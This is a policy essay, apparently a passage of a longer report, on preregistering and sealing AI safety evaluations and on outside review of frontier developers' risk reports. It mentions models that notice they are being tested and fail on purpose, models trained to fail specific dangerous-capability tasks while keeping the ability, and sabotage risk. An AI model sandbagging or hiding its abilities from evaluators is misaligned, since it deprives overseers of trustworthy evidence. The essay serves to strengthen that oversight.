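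*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes two registrations. Before building the test, its designers would register what it will measure, what kinds of task it will contain, how much access to the model it needs and how they will decide which tasks to include. Then, before running it, the evaluators would register their hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules, permitted deviations and the score they expect. If a developer registered only at the second point, it could build several tests, try them on its current model and register the one on which the model scored lowest.

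*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for behavioural experiments, in which researchers give AI models games, dilemmas or negotiations and study how they respond. Researchers would register the exact model version, every prompt in full, the settings, the limits on time and retries, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. They would also register how they will treat refusals. The treatment of refusals matters in safety tests too, because a developer could count a refusal as a failure to do the task, exclude it or ask again.

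The details of how an evaluation is specified can determine its result. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number, under 2,430 specifications. Depending on the specification, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and nobody will know. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, had doubted that it was worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. To reveal such attempts, the template also requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They could lie, but a reader who learns that a prompt was the fifteenth version can at least treat the result with more caution.

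Few people have adopted these ideas. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that AI research venues don't require preregistration, and that workshops on it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, drew few submissions in 2020 and 2021. Carro and colleagues wrote the six worked examples of their protocol themselves, basing five on existing studies and inventing the sixth. Some academics do preregister, such as Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), whose paper *PROMPT* sets out a preregistered protocol for comparing prompts for clinical AI, with locked test cases and blinded scoring. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has said that it uses preregistration too.

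None of these proposals gives an example of a frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) preregistering a safety evaluation. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a preregistration, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. This is weak evidence that developers don't preregister, because the database was compiled mostly from existing records that may not mention preregistration, and a developer could have registered a plan privately. But developers disclose little about their tests in general. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and the developers reported none.

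### Registering for the next model

Researchers usually preregister before they have data. With a public language model, a researcher can produce the data at any time, so they could try 50 prompts and then "preregister" the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this for studies that use models to label or classify data:

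1. The researcher settles the whole procedure using current models.
2. They define which future models will be eligible, precisely enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies.
3. They file the procedure and the definition with a time stamp.
4. They run the procedure on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The researcher can't adjust the prompt to suit a model that isn't available yet, and a prompt that produces a false result on one model often won't produce it on another.

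Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew what the result should be. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews of scientific papers as written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had chatbots, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had intervened in the participants' diets between the two days, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

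Thomas and colleagues imagined a dishonest researcher who wants to report that AI writes peer reviews, or that a diet programme works. They counted a manipulation as successful if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

The study used 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, released between August 2025 and May 2026. It also used 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings). One configuration was a plain request. Others included a hint about the desired answer, added worked examples, made the model's output more random or put ten items into one request.

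Write H(m, c) = 1 if configuration c produces the false result on model m, and H(m, c) = 0 if it doesn't. The mitigation rate is the share of successful manipulations that fail on the next model to give usable answers:

mitigation rate = (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and H(next model, c) = 0) / (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and a next model to test)

| Task | Manipulations that worked | Of these, failed on the next model | Mitigation rate | 95% confidence interval |
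|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Most of these results are retrospective, since 14 of the 20 models came out before Thomas and colleagues registered their protocol. They registered the configurations, thresholds and eligibility rules on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20, and they followed this protocol. Of the seven manipulations that had worked on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the registration, six failed on Grok 4.20.

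A researcher might try to game the protocol by registering whichever configuration had worked best on the latest model, or most often on all models so far, but these strategies would still have failed at least 60% of the time. When only one company's models were eligible, the mitigation rate was at least 50%, though some of those figures rest on very few cases. The protocol also didn't hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built a difference into the diaries, it showed up with the next model about as often as in a second run of the same model. The median wait for the next model would have been about ten days.

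Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not have ruled out a false result. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave one under at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search the configurations could have found it.

The 73% mitigation rate is easier to interpret when compared with results from configurations that nobody had selected. In the full diary results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached the 53% threshold. Manipulations that had worked on one model reached it on the next 27% of the time, so the researcher would have gained almost nothing by searching beforehand. Many of the false results that survived the protocol in the diary task therefore probably came from the low threshold. With 100 pairs, a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Searching helped more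 with the peer reviews, where the corresponding rates were 12% and 26%.

### When the developer already has the model

Thomas and colleagues could safely treat a model's release as the moment it became available, because academics, unlike developers, can't normally use unreleased models. Grok 4.20 was new to Thomas and colleagues on 31 March, but xAI's staff could have tested it earlier. If xAI had registered a safety test on 25 March for its next release, it might already have known the result.

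A developer's commitment protects readers only if it comes before the model exists, or if someone else holds the tests until it is time to run them. Developers can test partly trained versions of a model, so the safest deadline is the start of training. A regulator could enforce that deadline under a proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which would require companies to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later, companies might also have to submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, which would probably include their plans for evaluations and testing.

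A plan written that early may be out of date by the time the model is ready. Vaccaro's template allows for this through staged registration, in which researchers include rules for changing the plan when they write it. For example, a developer could promise to switch to a harder set of tasks if, on the day training ends, its current best model solves more than 90% of the practice tasks.

A developer can bias an evaluation even if it registers the tasks before training. It has tested the previous model, so it can guess which dangerous-capability tasks the next one will fail and register those. Like the prosecutor who openly designs a slanted investigation, it would keep its commitment, but a dangerous model could pass the evaluation too easily.

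Waiting for the next model also won't expose weak elicitation. The manipulations that Thomas and colleagues studied depended on the quirks of particular models, so they often failed on the next one. But a time limit too short for the task could hold back both the current model and the next. The plan therefore has to specify how hard the testers must try.

### A sample plan

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its next model can't break into a small hospital's computer network. Testers can show that the model's success rate is probably below some figure, but they can't prove that it would never succeed.

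Say they make 50 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the highest rate that the testers can't rule out with 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Even if all 50 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 6%. An attacker who succeeds 6% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of getting in within 12 attempts.

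| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

The calculation works only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers made ten attempts on each of five networks, and the model either can or can't break into a given network. They would then have five observations instead of 50, and five failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 45% across networks of that kind.

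The developer could register the following plan before it starts training the model.

| Choice | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 different simulated hospital networks, which an outsider draws at random from a pool of 500 |
| Minimum elicitation | A version of the model without safety training, equipped with standard hacking tools. Specialists spend at least four weeks improving the setup on 50 separate practice networks, then freeze the best version |
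| Number of attempts | One scored attempt per network, lasting up to 20 hours |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 100 attempts or at the second success. Repeat an attempt only if the software crashed, in the judgement of someone who can't see whether the attempt succeeded |
| Threshold | The developer may claim a success rate below 5% if there is at most one success |

A model with a true success rate of 5% would pass this test only 3.7% of the time. A much safer model, with a rate of 0.5%, would pass 91% of the time, so the developer runs some risk of failing a safe model. It could reduce that risk by running more attempts. The 5% threshold is a judgement about harm. If a single break-in could kill patients, the developer might need to show a rate below 1%, which would take 299 attempts without a success.

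A preregistration needs a stopping rule because a developer that wants the model to fail has a reason to look for faults in the test after each success and start again. If the developer could restart up to four times and report the set of 100 attempts with the fewest successes, a model with a 5% success rate would pass 17% of the time instead of 3.7%. Testing can safely stop at the second success, because the claim has already failed by then.

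**Elicitation.** The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to improve a model's performance without retraining it. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into steps, give it tools such as a command line, pick the best of several answers, or have several copies criticise one another. According to the institute, research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as training a model with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

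The plan sets a minimum, so testers can still add techniques they learn about later. They should try these out on the practice networks, because a setup adjusted to the scored networks might do well only on those. Carro and colleagues suggest a similar division, with some tests used to track progress during development and others reserved for the finished model.

The testers also need to know that the setup works. Before the scored attempts, they could run the model on ten easy networks that its predecessor broke into. If it failed on more than two, they would look for a fault, such as a broken tool.

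Finally, the developer should list every similar test it has run on earlier models, as Vaccaro's template would require. If its last model broke into 30 of 100 networks from one pool and the new plan uses a different pool, readers should know.

### Leaks, saturation and models that notice tests

If the developer publishes the plan in full, its tasks may end up in the data used to train the next model. A model that has memorised the answers to a test for a dangerous ability would look more dangerous than it is. It would be worse if the developer trained the model to refuse or fail those particular tasks, because the model would then look safe while keeping the ability. Publishing detailed instructions for testing attacks on hospitals could also help real attackers.

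The developer could publish everything in the plan except the networks. Readers would then know the number of attempts, the stopping rule and the threshold, but they couldn't check whether the developer had swapped hard networks for easy ones, or the reverse. Reuel and colleagues recognise this trade-off in their checklist, which covers both controls on access to sensitive tasks and how such controls make results harder to reproduce.

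Another objection is that tests saturate, meaning they become too easy to measure further progress, as Anthropic's clearest evaluations had by August 2026. Saturation doesn't undermine the hospital plan in the same way, because a model that breaks into every network has disproved the developer's claim. It causes more trouble when the registered tasks are much easier than what a model would have to do to cause real harm. The developer may then argue, perhaps correctly, that solving them no longer shows much, but it will be choosing new tests after seeing the results. To prevent this, the plan can state the score at which the tasks stop being informative and name the harder tasks that will replace them.

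A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more cautiously than usual, or fail on purpose. The calculation above assumes that failures reflect a lack of ability, so 50 deliberate failures wouldn't rule anything out. A plan can specify how testers will respond, though it can't stop a model from noticing a test. For example, testers could search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, and count those attempts as missing instead of failed. The plan could then require the developer to drop the claim if more than ten of the 100 attempts were missing.

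Without such a rule, a developer that found these signs afterwards could decide they didn't matter. Even with the rule, the testers would miss a model that noticed the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Sealing the plan

A developer can prove that it had written a plan by a certain date without showing it to anyone. It does this with a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. Sealing a plan takes four steps:

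1. The developer puts the plan, tasks and scoring rules into one file and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the file's hash and publishes it in a public registry, which records the date.
3. It runs the evaluation.
4. It releases the file, and anyone can calculate the hash again and check that it matches.

The random number stops people from guessing the contents. If the speed camera company had sealed a file that said only "baseline: 2023", the council could have hashed "baseline: 2021", "baseline: 2022" and "baseline: 2023" and seen which one matched.

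Sealing the plan keeps its tasks off the internet until the evaluation is over. If the tasks are too dangerous to publish even then, the developer can show the plan to a regulator, which can confirm that it matches the published hash. The public would have to trust the regulator about what the plan contained.

Once the developer opens the file, the tasks can leak into the training of later models. The developer can limit this by sealing each of the 500 networks separately, with its own random number, and opening only the 100 it used. The other 400 would remain available for the next model.

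A hash, like any time stamp, is useful only if readers also have a reliable record of when training began. Sealing the plan also doesn't hide it from the developer's own staff, who could train the model to fail the sealed tasks. Preventing that requires an outsider to write the tasks and keep them secret until the test begins.

A developer could also seal ten different plans and open only the one that gave the best result. Thomas and colleagues discuss the same trick with private preregistrations. They point out that the registration website AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF, another such site, makes every plan public after a set period. A registry that holds only hashes can't spot near-duplicates, because almost identical plans have completely different hashes. It could instead number each developer's sealed plans and require the developer to open all of them by a fixed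 date, to a regulator if not to the public. Readers could then treat any unopened plan as a failed test.

Sealing the tasks doesn't prevent saturation, and it only partly helps with models that notice when they are being tested. A model that has never seen the tasks can't recognise them from memory, but it may still notice unrealistic details, such as a hospital with no patients.

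## Could independent parties set the assumptions of an AI safety argument?

When an outsider writes a developer's test tasks and keeps them secret, the developer no longer controls one of its assumptions. Outsiders could take over other assumptions in three ways. A reviewer judges whether the developer's assumptions and evidence support its conclusion. A tester designs separate tests and runs them on the developer's models. A prescriber sets assumptions that every developer must use, as NICE does with the discount rate for drugs.

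| Role | Who chooses the assumptions | Example at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The developer, with an outsider criticising | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Separate testing | The outsider, within the access that the developer allows | METR's tests of internal models at four companies |
| Prescription | A government or standards body | A European list of risks that developers must assess |

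### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers began by sending Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that they expected their assessment to depend on, and asking the company to confirm them. Anthropic therefore couldn't avoid discussing an assumption by omitting it from its report, although METR wasn't able to publish the company's answers.

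The review also changed the argument. An earlier version of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version raised 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably it could monitor its models. It also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. Leamer wanted economists to ask themselves much the same thing before they looked at their data.

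METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was the staff survey that METR faulted for its small sample and framing. METR also thought the answer options were too coarse, and cited its own earlier research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing answer as negative.

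METR accepted the report's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but judged its evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Outsiders had a fair chance of noticing such automation because Opus 4.6 was on sale, but they would not have that chance with a model that a company used only internally.

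Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. METR published both reviews and recommended the original one, which showed readers what METR thought of the argument it first received.

METR's October 2026 review of another part of Anthropic's work had a narrower basis. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

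### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR went further when it assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because it did the analysis itself. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. Brinsa reports that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled the evidence and could turn down individual requests. METR still got more access than it expected. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

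In this assessment, an outsider set some of the assumptions. METR decided which period to compare recent progress with and how to model the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. But it made these choices in 2026, when most of the scores already existed. An analyst with no stake in the answer can still take a forking path, as the town's analyst did by looking at the chart before choosing weekdays. METR guarded against this by publishing what it would have found under other choices.

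Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't reached a conclusion yet, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, and it may have had a good reason. But a company that can withdraw a question partway through has some of the freedom of a researcher who quietly drops an outcome, although in this case METR told readers about the change.

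Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's account, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

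METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. That reliance matters more because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. METR's own team wasn't unanimous. Another competent group might have interpreted the same evidence differently, and the public can't check whether it would have.

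On 27 November 2026, the British House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter sent on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off.

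The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December. The distinction is sound, because Anthropic's stated worry is about rival developers and it had already shown the evidence to METR, which is not a rival. The company could reasonably ask how the committee would keep the material secure, but it didn't raise that in its first letter.

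Redactions were a much smaller problem in METR's first review. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report with and without redactions, and asked it to comment publicly on four things:

1. What kind of material had the company removed, and how much?
2. Were its stated reasons good ones?
3. Did the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
4. Did any of them bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

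METR found the redactions small and justified on balance. It asked Anthropic to summarise one set of missing details, about how much more capable its newer models were, and Anthropic added some information to the public version. The February 2026 report contained no specific redactions, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not consider whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A company can therefore avoid scrutiny of its redactions by leaving evidence out of the report altogether, unless the reviewer's terms also cover omissions.

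### Outsiders who run their own tests

A tester can replace a developer's crude prompts with better ones, whereas a reviewer can only notice them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement. METR looked at what harmful actions AI agents inside the companies could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. It gave each company a private report. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

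In the autumn of 2026, developers promised outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

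OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

"Access" can mean many things, and the differences affect what a test can show. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for evaluators to have appropriate access without defining it closely. Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels that could fill the gap:

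| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators get some access beyond that | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators can examine the model's internal workings | Comprehensive |

They also count testing time as part of access. An outsider with AL1 access and a few days couldn't carry out the hospital plan in the previous section, which requires a version of the model without safety training and four weeks to improve the setup. If every attempt failed, the outsider wouldn't know whether the model lacked the ability, had refused, or needed better tools.

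*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes auditing whole companies rather than single models. An auditor would use secure access to non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. The paper grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from examining a system for a limited time to checking continuously with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

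Grading audits in this way would show readers how much an audit could have missed. "METR reviewed the report" could describe the lightweight review by Jurkovic and colleagues or eleven weeks of interviews and internal data, much as "preregistered" in an economics article could mean a detailed plan or a bare registry entry. But even a thorough audit is a weak check if the standard is weak. If a company's policy lets it choose its own baseline, an auditor can confirm that the company followed the policy, but the company still chooses the baseline.

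### What the law requires in advance

European law comes closest to prescribing assumptions. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including source code. It can restrict a model's sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Europe, a developer that refuses an outsider's request may therefore face a penalty, which METR has no power to impose.

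The Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets out one way to comply with the Act. It fixes part of the threat model by requiring every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories therefore have to assess cyberattacks, which Anthropic left out of the core threat models in its August report.

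The Code also requires each signatory to state in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The signatory must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and allow a safety margin. But the signatory writes these criteria itself and may revise them if it explains why. It also doesn't have to freeze the tests, the amount of elicitation or the statistical rules before it sees a model's results.

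California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is even less strict. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons for the change. A company could therefore test a model, loosen a threshold and publish its reasons afterwards without breaking this rule.

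Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which is law, that would give the federal government a larger role in AI safety. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so someone in government would have to decide what counts as safe enough. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, leaving more of that decision to developers.

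Britain has strong testers but no such law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, the first being that acceptable harms and risk thresholds are undefined. The AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, with no guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee wants the government, answering to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

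### Dependence, expertise and secrecy

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the autumn assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models), which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR also can't do this work unless a developer gives it access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its access to companies in future.

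Developers also choose their evaluators. Suppose that, of three equally honest organisations, one always compares a company with the whole industry, while the others compare it with its own past. For Anthropic, using the industry comparison would have given an estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.9. A developer that knows each organisation's habits can pick the one likely to give the answer it wants, without putting pressure on anyone. Assigning evaluators at random, which helped in Gujarat's pollution audits, would prevent this, but it requires several qualified evaluators.

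Few independent parties could currently do this. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports, tested models from four companies and agreed to assess OpenAI. According to its website, it also works with the AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. If METR is wrong about how to bring out a model's abilities, the mistake could affect several companies' safety arguments and the advice regulators receive. Companies also recruit from the same small pool of people as METR. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

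Under the Code of Practice, a signatory that searches early and still can't find a qualified independent evaluator may go ahead without one, provided it takes the extra uncertainty into account. This is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more of them.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because publishing the evidence can do both harm and good. Details of how a company trains its models could help rivals go faster, but could also help them be safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that competing companies find it socially and legally difficult to share information privately, so they learn about each other's safety practices mainly from what they publish. Publication also allows scientists who don't gain from faster progress to judge whether an evaluator was competent or too friendly to the company.

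Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face and thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Even so, METR didn't publish its prompts or code. The November assessment of Anthropic fell much further short of letting readers judge the evidence for themselves. A regulator or committee that could read the redacted evidence in confidence would provide a useful second opinion, but the wider scientific community still couldn't check either opinion.

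### Are standards premature?

Evaluators disagree about whether any safety claims are precise enough yet to verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outsiders try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the evaluators' findings little weight.

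Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about verification. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A company can report good results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the model to do well on them. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses and look for new evidence, as scientists do, and wait to set common standards until there is more to base them on.

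A premature standard could do more harm than one developer's bad assumption, because every developer would adopt it at once. If a regulator had required all companies to test for self-copying at the level Anthropic chose in 2023 and later abandoned, they would all have spent effort on a threshold that at least one of them considered mistaken. A company that passed could also have presented the result as official reassurance.

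But Cotra's argument applies to some claims more than others. Current methods can't establish that a model has no dangerous goals, but the claim that progress has not doubled is much easier to examine once someone has defined it. METR examined that claim and reached a different view from the one Anthropic had published. The disputes about that threshold came partly from its wording and the choice of comparison, both of which can be addressed without a way to determine a model's goals.

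### Rules that an outsider could write now

The faults METR found in the February staff survey show how much an outsider could settle without inside knowledge. Suppose a developer asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and 19 say no and one doesn't answer. If the developer counts the missing answer as a no, it can report that nobody thought the model could. It would have to report one in 20 if an outsider had set a rule that missing answers count as yes.

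Even 20 clear noes would be weak evidence, because by the calculation used for the hospital tests, up to 14% of all the company's researchers could still think the model was capable of it. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 answers, all of them no. Someone who had never seen the model could write the rule on missing answers, set the minimum sample and draft the question. They could do this once for all developers, well before the next survey.

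| Assumption | Who could set it now | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, sample size and missing answers in a survey | An outsider | Very little |
| Number of attempts and statistical test | An outsider | Tests differ in cost |
| Baseline for measuring progress | An outsider, using past results | Companies had their slow periods at different times |
| Verdict when the evidence is inconclusive | A government | It involves a judgement about acceptable risk |
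| Kinds of misuse to consider | An outsider, with specialist advice | Some details are too dangerous to publish |
| Ways a model could do harm inside the company | The developer, with an outsider adding to the list | Only insiders know what the model can reach |
| Best methods of elicitation | The developer and a tester together | They vary from model to model |
| Weight given to internal signs of faster research | The developer, with a reviewer who sees the data | Companies keep the data secret |

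A baseline needs more care than a survey rule. If a regulator told every company to compare its progress with 2024, a company that made little progress that year would appear to be accelerating. The regulator could instead use each company's fastest year of sustained progress before a certain date as the baseline, and specify which index to use and how to treat a single large jump. It would have to do this before the next models' scores came in. Otherwise it would be choosing knowing the results, and companies would lobby for whichever period suited them.

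Deciding how to treat inconclusive evidence is a policy choice, even though a statistician could easily write the rule. A cautious rule will sometimes require unnecessary precautions, and a lenient one will sometimes fail to stop a real danger. The Commons committee's view that government should choose which risks to accept applies most directly here, because evaluators have no special authority to make that choice and developers have a stake in the outcome.

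Elicitation requires both kinds of knowledge. An outsider can set a minimum, like the one in the hospital plan. The developer knows which tools and prompts suit its new model, but has a reason not to mention the best ones. A tester with employee-like access could look up how the company's engineers get the most out of the model and require the safety tests to use the same methods.
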